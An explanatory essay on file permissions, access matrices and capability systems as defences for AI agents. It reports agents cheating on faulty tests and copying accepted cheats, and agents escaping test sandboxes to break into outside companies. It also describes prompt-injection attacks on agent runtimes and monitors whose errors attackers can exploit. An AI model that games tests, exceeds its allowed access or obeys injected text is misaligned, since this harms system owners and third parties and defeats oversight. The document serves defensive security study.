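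When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated as well, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That gap probably overstates how much one agent influences another. The agents in those teams were free to cheat or not, so the ones that saw a cheat may have been working on problems that made cheating more likely. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many cheats the record contained. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. The effect was still large, but many Luna agents cheated without any example.

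One cause was a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and did not receive it. The agents seem to have read a description of how the checking worked as permission to break the rule. A person might draw the same conclusion in an office where everyone ignores a regulation and the managers accept the results.

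An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that a rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that passes the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection, provided they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

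Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and it never cheated. This may depend on the setting, since another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid's own evidence comes from programming problems with a single faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

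File permissions would not have prevented any of this. Every agent had a private copy of its task and was allowed to write code there, so a kernel would have received only legitimate requests. The shared record was also legitimate. A code repository or team directory on an ordinary computer could spread a bad example in the same way, even with exactly the permissions its owner intended.

### Lowered safeguards, broken environments and small percentages

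One could reply to the Hugging Face incident that customers don't use models in that condition. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and runtime that customers get. In preliminary tests, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also found that the monitoring it now applies to models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

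This is good evidence that an agent in a finished product is much less likely to attack another company. It is weaker evidence that agents are cooperative users, because the improvement comes from added instructions and supervision, and a computer's owner may run an agent that has neither. OpenAI expects openly available models to reach comparable abilities soon. Lowered safeguards explain why the models agreed to hack, but they do not explain as well why the models left the assigned target. The agents in Vaid's main experiments were released models with an explicit rule against cheating, and many of them broke it.

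Others can fairly blame the environment. OpenAI gave agents unsolvable tasks and connected their supposedly separate sandboxes to one service that they could write to and that could reach the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the escape to familiar errors. Some routes to the internet lacked a check, information could pass between agents meant to be isolated, and the package service gave them more access than they needed. It concludes that the incident does not prove containment ineffective.

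Anthropic's more serious incidents partly support this reply. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. An agent that attacks a real system after its operators told it everything was simulated looks more like a mistaken user than a disobedient one.

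The agents that attacked Hugging Face had less of an excuse, since their own reasoning described the target as a real outside company. A better environment would probably have contained many of them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling in recent internal tests, although models did exploit configuration errors. But a bad environment explains only how the agents got out, not why they kept looking for a way out when they could have reported that the task was impossible, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments. Ordinary computers also have broken tasks and careless settings that a user could exploit.

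Finally, such cases are a tiny share of what agents do. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe. For milder behaviour, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published findings on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (individual outputs).

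These figures fit the assumption that most users cooperate, at least when measured per action. But a rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 circumventions per million completions, and a busy agent produces completions all day. The search for severe incidents also has a weakness, because in many of the 481 million transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system.

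The larger difficulty is that the failures come in clusters. Copies of a model share the same training and often the same task, and they may read one another's notes, so one agent's misbehavior is stronger evidence about the others than one person's would be about the other users of a machine. Most of OpenAI's agents never used the message board, but more than nine in ten of those established on it joined the attack. An administrator who plans for the average rate of misbehavior will therefore be prepared for an occasional bad action by one agent, but not for several hundred agents that start breaking the same rule on the same afternoon.

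## File permissions and the assumption that a program does what its user wants

File permissions work against an uncooperative user, because the kernel refuses a forbidden request no matter who makes it. They offer much less protection against a program that acts against its user's wishes. The kernel gives every program that runs under Ana's user ID the same access as Ana, so a single untrustworthy program she starts can expose her private files. Researchers have known about this weakness since the early 1970s, but mainstream systems kept the design. An AI agent makes the weakness more serious, since a document it reads can change what it does.

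### Three files and nine bits

Every Unix file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. Three of the bits apply to the owner, three to members of the group and three to everyone else. Each set has one bit for reading, one for writing and one for running the file as a program. Unix displays the bits as letters, with a dash for each missing permission, so `rw-r-----` means the owner can read and write the file, the group can only read it, and everyone else can do neither.

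Suppose Ana owns three files, all of which belong to the group `paper`. She and Ben are members of this group, but a third user, Chloe, is not. Everyone can search the directories that lead to the files, which have these permissions:

- `notes`: `rw-------`
- `draft`: `rw-r-----`
- `schedule`: `rw-r--r--`

| Request | Bits the kernel applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana changes `notes` | owner, `rw-` | allowed |
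| Ben reads `notes` | group, `---` | refused |
| Ben reads `draft` | group, `r--` | allowed |
| Ben changes `draft` | group, `r--` | refused |
| Chloe reads `draft` | others, `---` | refused |
| Chloe reads `schedule` | others, `r--` | allowed |
| Chloe changes `schedule` | others, `r--` | refused |

The kernel applies only the first set that fits the user. If Ana removed her own read permission from `draft`, Ben could still read it but she could not, even though she also belongs to the group. She could restore the permission, since an owner can always change the bits. Deleting a file depends on the directory's permissions, not the file's. If the group could write to the directory, Ben could normally delete `draft` even without permission to edit it.

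Nine bits also can't express every permission a user might want to grant. If Ana wants to let Chloe but not Ben read `draft`, she needs another group, and on a traditional system only the administrator can create one. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987), a manual from the US National Computer Security Center, recommended access control lists instead, which name individual users for each file. Linux, macOS and Windows now support such lists.

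### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, proposed a model that covers nearly all of these schemes. It is a table, the access matrix, with a row for each domain and a column for each object. An object is anything that needs protection, such as a file. A domain is a context in which a program has certain powers. Each cell lists what the domain can do to the object. For Ana's files, with one row per account, the matrix looks like this:

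| | `notes` | `draft` | `schedule` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | own, read, write | own, read, write | own, read, write |
| Ben | none | read | read |
| Chloe | none | none | read |

The model also has rules for changing the table. Whoever has the "own" right to an object can add any right to that object in any row. A domain that doesn't own the object can pass on a right it holds only if that right carries a mark called the copy flag. Lampson wanted the flag because otherwise nothing would stop a half-finished program from giving away access to everything it could use. Unix has the owner's rule but no copy flag, so Ben can't change the permissions on `draft`, though he can copy the text into his own file and share that.

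Lampson wrote that a community of "friendly and infallible users" would need no protection, but that real users are far from infallible, "not to mention their programs". By 1971, in his account, designers had realised that the reasons for protecting users from one another applied just as strongly to programs. A row in the matrix can therefore represent a single program. But traditional Unix has one row per account, so all of Ana's programs share hers.

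### Predicting where a right will spread

Before Ana gives someone access to a file, she might want to know who could eventually get it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) investigated in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether a computer can always work this out. They described a protection system as an access matrix and a fixed list of commands. Each command checks for certain rights in certain cells, then carries out one or more basic steps. A step can add or delete a right, or create or destroy an object or a subject (an active entity, such as a process). For example, the command that lets Ana's friend read a file checks that Ana's row contains "own" for that file, then adds "read" for it to the friend's row.

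In their terms, a right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leaks it. They proved that no general procedure can decide, for every protection system and every starting matrix, whether the matrix is safe.

The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols along a tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on it becomes a right that the subject holds to itself. Each square "owns" the next one, which keeps them in order. Another right marks the machine's current square and state. Each of the machine's moves corresponds to one command, and a particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A procedure that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any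 Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

Harrison and colleagues also found a restricted case in which a procedure does exist. In a "mono-operational" system, each command carries out a single basic step. Such a command can't both create an object and add rights to it, so creating many new objects does not help to bring about a leak. If the system starts with *s* subjects, *o* objects (a count that includes the subjects) and *g* kinds of right, their proof gives a limit on the shortest sequence that leads to a leak:

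length ≤ *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1

A program can then try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the proof wrongly ignored commands that delete rights. Their corrected proof confirms that the restricted problem is decidable, and the general impossibility result also stands. But Unix is not mono-operational, because creating a file takes two steps: creating the object and recording its owner.

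The impossibility result rules out only a single procedure that works for all systems. A designer can still prove that a particular system is safe, or choose rules that make safety easy to decide. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* of the textbook Computer Security: Art and Science, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system with such rules in the same year. Deciding safety in that system takes time proportional to the system's size.

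For agents, how the test is applied matters more than the theorem. Ana can always give away access to her own files, so a test that includes her will always report a possible leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore advised first removing the owner from the matrix, along with anyone else the owner trusts not to pass the right on. When the matrix has one row per account, removing Ana also removes every program she runs. A finding of no possible leak then assumes that those programs are as trustworthy as she is.

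### A Trojan horse with valid permissions

Jordan showed how badly this assumption can fail with a story about two users, Doe and Drake. Doe has a sensitive file that nobody else can read. Drake writes a useful program with a hidden function and persuades Doe to run it. The program runs with Doe's identity, so it can read the sensitive file and copy its contents into a file that Drake can read. Doe notices nothing because the program appears to work perfectly.

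Every decision the kernel made in this story was correct. It checked whose program was making the request, but not what the program was doing or why. Drake never gained a right to Doe's file either, so correctly answering Harrison and colleagues' question about that file would still have missed the leak. Jordan called this a "fundamental flaw" of discretionary access control and concluded that such controls restrain only honest users and prevent accidents. Stopping a determined attacker requires other measures, such as mandatory access control.

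In *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998), Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the US National Security Agency made a broader case against relying on discretionary controls, the rules that owners set. The agency later produced SELinux, a set of mandatory controls for Linux. They argued that a malicious user with access to sensitive data can release it, and that a careless user can break an organisation's policy with one wrong setting, so the policy depends on every user being careful all the time. Even a careful and honest user is exposed, because a faulty or malicious program can misuse the user's permissions or change them without the user's knowledge.

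They also argued that the line between data and programs was disappearing. A file that looked like harmless data might contain code, so a user could let in malicious code without deciding to install a program. So "even a careful and knowledgeable user" of a single-user computer was no longer safe. They were thinking of programs embedded in web pages and documents, but the argument applies even better to a language model, which can treat any text as an instruction.

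Mao, Li and colleagues, in *Trojan Horse Resistant Discretionary Access Control*, agreed about the danger but disagreed about its cause. They thought that owners' choices about who can use which file were mostly sound and easy to understand, while SELinux's rules were daunting even for experts. They blamed how the kernel decides who is making a request. It holds a single principal responsible, although whoever wrote the program or any data the program has read may also have influenced the request. Existing checks therefore protect files only if every program is benign and handles malicious input correctly.

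They proposed recording everyone who might have influenced a process and allowing a request only if the file's permissions would let each of them make it. After Doe's process started Drake's program, the system would record both Doe and Drake as influences, and the kernel would refuse to open Doe's private file. Mao and colleagues built a version of this for Linux, which suggests that owners could keep control of their files with less exposure to Trojan horses.

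### The same three files with an agent

Suppose Ana starts an agent from her shell and asks it to compare `draft` with a report that someone has emailed to her. The report contains misleading text, and the model treats it as an instruction to fetch her private notes. The runtime makes these requests:

| Request by the agent's runtime | Kernel's decision | What Ana wants |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | allowed | yes |
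| Read `draft` | allowed | yes |
| Read `notes` | allowed | no |

The kernel treats the last request as if Ana had made it herself. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program induced to use its authority by someone who lacks that authority.

This resembles Drake's trick but takes less work. Drake had to write a useful program, get Doe to run it, and have an account on the machine to collect the result, whereas whoever wrote the report needs no program or account. The runtime may be free of bugs and come from a company Ana has good reason to trust. Checking where software comes from is a reasonable defence against Trojan horses, but it does not help if the harmful part arrives as ordinary text.

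An agent can also do damage by changing the permission bits. If Ana asks it to share `draft` with Chloe, the quickest solution is to make the file readable by everyone, because the bits can't grant access to Chloe alone. The kernel would allow this, since the request comes from the owner's account. Nobody has misled the agent, and Ana may never notice that every user of the machine can read her draft.

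The tracking proposed by Mao and colleagues would help with the misleading report, but it could also block legitimate work. Once an agent had read the report, the kernel would mark it as influenced from outside and refuse to let it open `notes`. The kernel would also refuse to let it open `draft`, so the agent could not carry out the comparison unless it had read `draft` first. Such restrictions would limit agents because much of their usefulness comes from combining private files with outside material. Mao and colleagues allow exceptions for chosen programs, on the assumption that those programs process their input correctly, but a model open to prompt injection does not meet that condition.

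### Sixteen attacks on four agent runtimes

If the kernel can't tell a misled agent from its owner, the runtime could try to impose limits of its own. Pirch and colleagues tested whether current runtimes do so. They developed their comparison, with the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as a kernel, into a fuller one:

- Tools correspond to system calls.
- Skills, which are add-ons that often come from third parties, correspond to programs.
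- The text that the model works from corresponds to memory.
- The gateway through which messages arrive corresponds to the network.

By this standard, a runtime should enforce its rules even if an attacker controls everything the model produces.

They chose four open-source runtimes, each the most popular of its type on GitHub in May 2026:

- OpenClaw has the most features and does not use a sandbox by default.
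- IronClaw is a rewrite designed for security, which runs many tools in small sandboxes.
- Nanobot is deliberately small, with a core of under 6,000 lines of code. Its sandbox is off by default, but Pirch and colleagues turned it on, as its documentation recommends.
- NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container and filters its network connections.

The tests covered 16 attack scenarios. In 11 of them the attacker was a person who could send the agent messages, and in the other five the attacker supplied a skill. Each runtime had its own virtual machine, which was reset to the same saved state before every test. A monitor in the kernel recorded whether the forbidden event happened, so the result did not depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials. The model was Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download.

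| Protection under test (number of attacks) | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface to tools (2) | 2 | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users, skills and memory (5) | 5 | 3 (2 not applicable) | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network and message filtering (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protected logs and audits (2) | 2 | 1 (1 not applicable) | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 |
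| Successful attacks (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Every attack worked on OpenClaw. Seven of the 12 applicable attacks worked on IronClaw, compared with seven of 15 on Nanobot. Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features.

Sandboxing was the most effective protection. Against the three runtimes that used it, only two of 15 attacks in that category succeeded, and Pirch and colleagues attributed both to minor mistakes. One test closely matches the example of Ana's notes, with a secret stored in the owner's home folder. OpenClaw sent the secret to the attacker, while the other three did not.

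Isolation within the agent was much weaker. In the same three runtimes, 11 of the 13 applicable attacks in that category worked. A sandbox around the whole agent can keep it away from the owner's files, but it does little to separate the people, skills and documents that the agent handles inside the sandbox.

Two attacks succeeded against all four runtimes. In one, a person who was allowed to message the agent obtained a secret that another person had given it. In the other, the agent sent an unwanted message to a third party, although all four runtimes are designed for it to reply only to people who contact it. The kernel's file permissions can't easily prevent the first attack, because the runtime serves everyone from one account and the kernel therefore treats them as a single user. A time-sharing system would have given each person an account, so in this respect the runtimes reintroduce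 a problem that Multics and Unix had solved.

All four runtimes also share two design faults. They mix trusted and untrusted text, and they control file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages. Pirch and colleagues think known methods can fix many of the resulting weaknesses. For example, a runtime could give each tool call only the data it needs and store logs where the agent can't rewrite them.

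They point out a limit to their comparison. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and prevent it from running as code, but no one has a reliable equivalent for the text a model reads.

The choice of model mattered more for OpenClaw than for IronClaw. Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests on both runtimes with three other models. With GPT-5.5, the most resistant, six of the seven successful attacks on IronClaw still worked, but only five of the 16 on OpenClaw did. They conclude that a substantial part of the attacks does not depend on the model. But the OpenClaw result is evidence that a good model can prevent many attacks that the runtime allows.

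However, that protection is less dependable than a refusal by the kernel. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 blanked out another user's secret in its reply, but it had already retrieved the secret, which it was forbidden to access. Pirch and colleagues also did not adapt their attacks on OpenClaw to each new model because of the cost, so five is probably an underestimate of how many would work.

The study has other limits. It used recommended or default settings, which an owner could tighten, and tested each runtime with only one messaging service. It counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three trials, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The 16 scenarios cover only direct attacks, so a runtime that withstood all of them could still be insecure.

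### A separate account for each app or agent

Jordan suggested in 1987 that a system could limit Trojan horses by giving each process its own small domain containing only the objects it needs. A simple way to approximate this on an existing system is to give a program its own account, which adds a row to the access matrix.

Android has for years used the Linux kernel's user IDs to separate apps. It normally assigns each app its own ID when the phone's owner installs it, and the kernel then keeps a game out of a banking app's private files by the same comparison that keeps Ben out of Ana's. The user ID, which represented a person on a time-sharing system, mostly represents a program on a phone, and Android does not assume that the program does what the owner wants. Android asks the owner's permission before an app can use shared data such as contacts. Pirch and colleagues warn that people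 tire of such requests and tend to approve too much, and expect the same problem with agents.

Microsoft has applied the idea to agents in Windows. In October 2025, it announced that agents such as Copilot Actions would run under a separate standard account and that the feature would be off by default (Microsoft, 2025). In November, it added that agents would have minimal permissions and could access only the resources the user explicitly grants (Microsoft, 2025). Agents must also carry a digital signature from a trusted source, which lets Windows block any that turn out to be harmful.

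Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*, a support page for the preview, says the agent works in its own Windows session alongside the user's. This takes fewer resources than a full virtual machine. Windows Latest (2025), a news site, reported that access control lists also prevent the agent's account from exceeding the permissions of the user who enabled it. That is only an upper limit, and in Ana's case it would include her private notes, so any useful restriction depends on which permissions she chooses not to grant.

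Suppose Ana's agent now runs under the account `ana-agent`, which does not belong to the group `paper`. She uses an access control list to let it read `draft` and puts the emailed report in its own directory. The misleading text may still fool the model, but when the runtime tries to open `notes`, the kernel denies access because `ana-agent` is neither the owner nor a group member. The agent also can't make `draft` readable by everyone, because it does not own the file. This protection does not depend on the model's judgement, and it uses only mechanisms that Linux already has.

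The account does not control what happens to a file once the agent has read it. If reading the report leads the agent to send `draft` to a stranger, the file permissions do not prevent this, because Ana deliberately let the agent read the file. Preventing it requires a limit on where the agent can send data.

A single account also doesn't separate the agent's tasks from one another. If Ana lets the agent read her medical records on Monday and a stranger's report on Tuesday, the same user ID can read both unless she withdraws the earlier permission. In NemoClaw, for example, the container protected the owner's files, but all five attacks on isolation inside the agent succeeded. A separate account for every task would be safer, but somebody would have to create each one and decide what access it needs.

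Windows Latest (2025) reported that agents in the Windows preview could by default use all the installed apps available to the user, although the owner could install apps for particular accounts instead. But many permissions that people care about exist only inside an app. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* gives the example of someone who wants an agent to draft an email but not send it, which no permission bit can express. The essay proposes that apps offer agents a separate set of commands, so that the owner can withhold the one for sending. It also warns that an agent that works through the ordinary screen can see whatever is displayed there, including private messages.

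The kernel does not control online services. If Ana signs the agent in to her email provider with her own password, the provider will usually treat the agent's requests as hers, whatever user ID the agent has on her computer. The new row in her local matrix has no effect there, and the provider is again relying on the assumption that a program does what its user wants.

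## Capabilities and the choice of what to hand over

A separate account keeps Ana's agent away from her private notes, but it gives the agent the same access for every task. Capabilities are an older way to set much finer limits. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. In a capability system, a program can use only the objects for which it holds capabilities, whether it is hostile or has been misled. But someone has to choose which capabilities to hand over, and that choice is much harder when the program is an agent.

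### How a program gets, uses and passes on a capability

*Early Capability Architectures* credits Dennis and Van Horn of MIT with introducing the word "capability" in 1966. They described a supervisor for a computer with many simultaneous users, in which every computation has its own list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of stored data, and states what the computation may do with it. A program that compares Ana's `draft` with an emailed report might have this list:

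| Entry | Object | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `draft` | read |
| 2 | `report` | read |
| 3 | `comparison` | read, write |

The program refers to objects by their position in the list, so it reads the draft by using entry 1. It can't reach `notes`, because no entry points to it and only the supervisor can add one. If the program tries to use entry 4, the supervisor suspends it and alerts the program that set up its list.

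A program can also start another computation with a separate list and copy some of its own entries into that list. It can pass on the same rights or fewer, so a program that may read and write `comparison` can grant read access only. The program can later delete entries from the other list. When it calls a shared service, it can pass a capability with the request, and the service then has that capability as well as its own.

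One of their main reasons for separate lists was debugging. A program under test is likely to be faulty, so they wanted to keep it away from its author's permanent files. Their design therefore did not need the assumption behind Unix file permissions that a program does what its user wants.

In Lampson's access matrix, a capability list is a row, which the system keeps with the program. An access list is a column, which the system keeps with the file. Many people concluded that the two are equivalent. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, disagreed, because the matrix shows who has access at one moment and leaves out how access changes. They described three practical differences:

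- With access lists, a program gets a file's name from one place and its permission from another. A capability supplies both together.
- An access list has to name everyone who may use the file, so administrators keep the set of names small and stable. In practice the names are accounts. Capability systems can treat every running program separately, even if programs start and stop all the time.
- Whoever may change one entry in an access list can usually change the whole list for that file. In a capability system, each program manages the capabilities it holds.

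Miller and colleagues used "ambient authority" to mean permission that a program exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions work this way. A program that calls `open` presents no credential, and the system allows or denies the request based on the account the program runs under. They compared this to a world where doors have no keys and each opens by itself for the right person.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

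Ambient authority cost Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, some of its billing records in about 1977. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told the story with inessential details changed:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output.
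2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a licence to write any file in that directory.
3. The directory also contained BILL, the file with the billing information.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
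5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler changed BILL for a user who had no right to change it, even though the compiler's own work did not require the change. This made the compiler a confused deputy, like the agent that fetched Ana's notes for a stranger.

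Hardy found it surprisingly hard to decide what to fix. The compiler could have refused to write output to any file in SYSX, but some users might have had a legitimate reason to send output there. It could have refused to write to BILL by name, but then the staff would have had to update the compiler for every other sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the licence.

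Tymshare then added a system call that let a program use either its own authority or that of the person who ran it. This would have protected BILL, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and not all authority concerned files. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the staff would have given the compiler a capability for STAT alone, and each user would have supplied another for the debugging output. A user without the right to write to BILL could not have supplied a capability for it, and the file's name alone would not have given the compiler access. The compiler would have needed no list of sensitive files, because each capability both identifies a file and authorises its use.

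Hardy worked for a company that developed a capability system, KeyKOS, so he had a stake in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound without his testimony. Miller and colleagues add that a deputy must remember what each capability is for, as well as hold separate ones. Someone who carries several keys and tries each of them on a door can still open the wrong door for a stranger.

### Capsicum and the different "capabilities" of Linux

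Unix already had something close to a capability in the file descriptor, which refers to one open file. A program can't forge a descriptor but can pass it to another program. However, the program that called `open` to get the descriptor relied on ambient authority. A descriptor can also carry more rights than its holder needs. For example, one opened only for reading may still let a program change the file's permission bits.

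Linux uses the word "capabilities" differently, for pieces of root's privilege based on a draft of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems. One of them, CAP_CHOWN, lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine. Miller and colleagues point out that the set of these privileges is fixed, so none of them can stand for a particular file such as `draft`.

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added real capabilities to FreeBSD, a widely used version of Unix. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, then makes a system call to enter capability mode. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that depend on names shared across the whole system, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. Neither the program nor any program it starts can leave this mode. It can still use the descriptors it holds and receive others.

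Capsicum also lets a program wrap a descriptor to allow only some of about 60 kinds of operation. A descriptor for a directory gives access only to the files below that directory. The kernel enforces both limits, so an attacker who takes over the program gets only the rights the program still has.

Watson and colleagues adapted several existing programs. Putting `tcpdump`, a network tool with a history of security flaws, into capability mode took two lines of code, and restricting it more tightly took about ten. The compression program `gzip` took 409 lines, which increased its code by about 16%, and each run took 2.4 milliseconds longer. Google's Chromium browser took only about 100 lines, because its developers had already split it into processes that could work with limited access.

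The difficult part was finding out what a program needs. After the first change, `tcpdump` could no longer look up the names of computers on the network. The lookup code didn't open its configuration file until the first lookup, and by then the program was in capability mode. Watson and colleagues found the cause by tracing the program's requests, and could then fix it once for everyone because `tcpdump` does the same job each time. In Capsicum the developer writes the security policy into the program, so the developer has to understand what the program does.

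### Taking a capability back and keeping it from spreading

Miller and colleagues show how an owner can make a capability useless after giving it to a program, although they concede that the program keeps it. This answers critics who have long claimed that an owner can't take a capability back. Ana can create a small forwarding program that passes requests to `draft`, and give the agent a capability for the forwarder. She keeps a second capability that switches the forwarding off. Once she uses it, the agent's capability no longer gives access to `draft`, and neither do any copies the agent has given to others. Redell described this method in 1974.

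The other standard objection is that a system can't confine capabilities because programs can pass them on freely. In the systems that Miller and colleagues defend, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach through another capability. If no chain of capabilities connects the agent to another program, the agent can't pass that program anything.

Boebert had argued in 1984 that this was not enough to protect military secrets. In Boebert's example, one program works with secret data and another with unclassified data. The secret program may read unclassified files but must not write to them. If the unclassified program stores its write capability in an unclassified file, the secret program can read that capability and use it to release secrets.

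Miller and colleagues accept that the example applies to systems that store capabilities as ordinary data. Nearly all capability systems store capabilities separately from data, so permission to read a file's data does not include permission to take capabilities from it. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that systems with this separation can enforce both confinement and the military rule.

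Jerry Leichter complained that *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the model (quoted in a mailing-list post by Frantz, 2015). His complaint has some merit, since Ana must set up the forwarder before she hands over access. But Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs against capabilities considered only the arrangement of access rights and left out what programs, such as the forwarder, can do to control access.

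Both objections are stronger for agents that use online services. An agent often accesses these services with a token, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. A model can copy a token into an email or a web form as easily as any other text, so Boebert's problem applies here too. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from the technology company Tencent, proposes keeping tokens and passwords in a gateway outside the agent. The agent would receive only references tied to its current task, and the gateway would carry out the approved requests.

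Someone also has to remember to revoke access when the agent no longer needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each use of a permission and maintaining least privilege over time. An agent that needed Ana's medical records only on Monday may pass every check and still have access to them on Friday. Revoking access quickly doesn't undo what the agent has already read or sent.

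### What a misled agent can still do

The list of three capabilities would protect `notes` from the misleading report, as a separate account would, because the model could supply the file's name but would not gain access by doing so.

If Ana also wants the agent to send the comparison to Ben, she has to give it a way to send email. A misled agent could then combine two capabilities that Ana deliberately gave it and send `draft` to a stranger, as it could with a separate account.

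Hardy's compiler would have been safe with capabilities because its code would always have used one for statistics and the other for debugging output. In an agent, the model decides which capability to use for what, and outside text can influence that decision. Capabilities therefore limit what a misled agent can reach, but they don't stop it from misusing what it has. Ana would be safer with a narrower capability that can send messages only to Ben, or can send only the file `comparison`.

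Common agent software often lacks this precision. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several agent frameworks, found that they controlled which tools an agent could use but by default did not authorise each call. A tool that can email anyone is a very broad capability, even if it is the only tool the agent has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that limits should also cover the exact recipient or file, the amount of data returned to the model, and the authority an agent passes to sub-agents.

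Combinations of permissions across several agents are even harder to review. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve access for someone else. Each permission may look harmless to an administrator who reviews it separately. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, and counting the permissions of everyone an agent can influence as part of its reach. This is deliberately cautious, because an agent that can influence another may never do so.

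### Nobody to write the policy

For ordinary software such as an Android app, the developer knows what the app is for, selects the permissions it needs, and presents them to the user. Other people can examine the code to check whether the app needs them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents have no equivalent, because "there is no app developer and there is no app". The model has only the user's request in ordinary language, from which it in effect makes up a new program each time.

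In one example, a user asks an agent to comment "we're done" on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers track their work. The ideal policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. No developer could have written this policy in advance, since nobody knew the task until the user typed it.

The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which needs different permissions. The system could erase everything the agent has read and predict a fresh policy from the new request. This is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the system keeps the earlier text, someone who wrote a misleading comment on the issue might influence the new policy.

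Sometimes an agent legitimately needs more access partway through a task. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary may have to cover both, and a policy limited to issue 745 would prevent this. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore don't think a system can simply forbid agents to act on new instructions. Whether a change is legitimate depends on where the instruction came from and how much it alters the task.

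This argument is strongest for general-purpose agents. If a company uses an agent only to enter invoices into its accounts, a developer can list the few files and services it needs, much as developers do for phone apps. That agent will still read untrusted documents, but its permissions need not change with every request. Owners can therefore avoid some of the problem by giving up the flexibility that makes a general agent attractive.

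A second model could write the policy, but nobody can yet guarantee that the policy would match the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why this is so difficult. The policy would have to allow and forbid the same actions as the request in every situation, and ordinary language is rarely that precise. For example, an instruction not to share sensitive data does not define "sensitive". Most systems that translate requests into policies rely on a model whose output nobody validates.

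A second model could instead judge each action as it happens, but it would also make mistakes. Christodorescu and colleagues note that even if a monitor is right 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Attackers can search for the inputs that produce errors, so an average error rate understates the danger.

### Attempts to supply the policy

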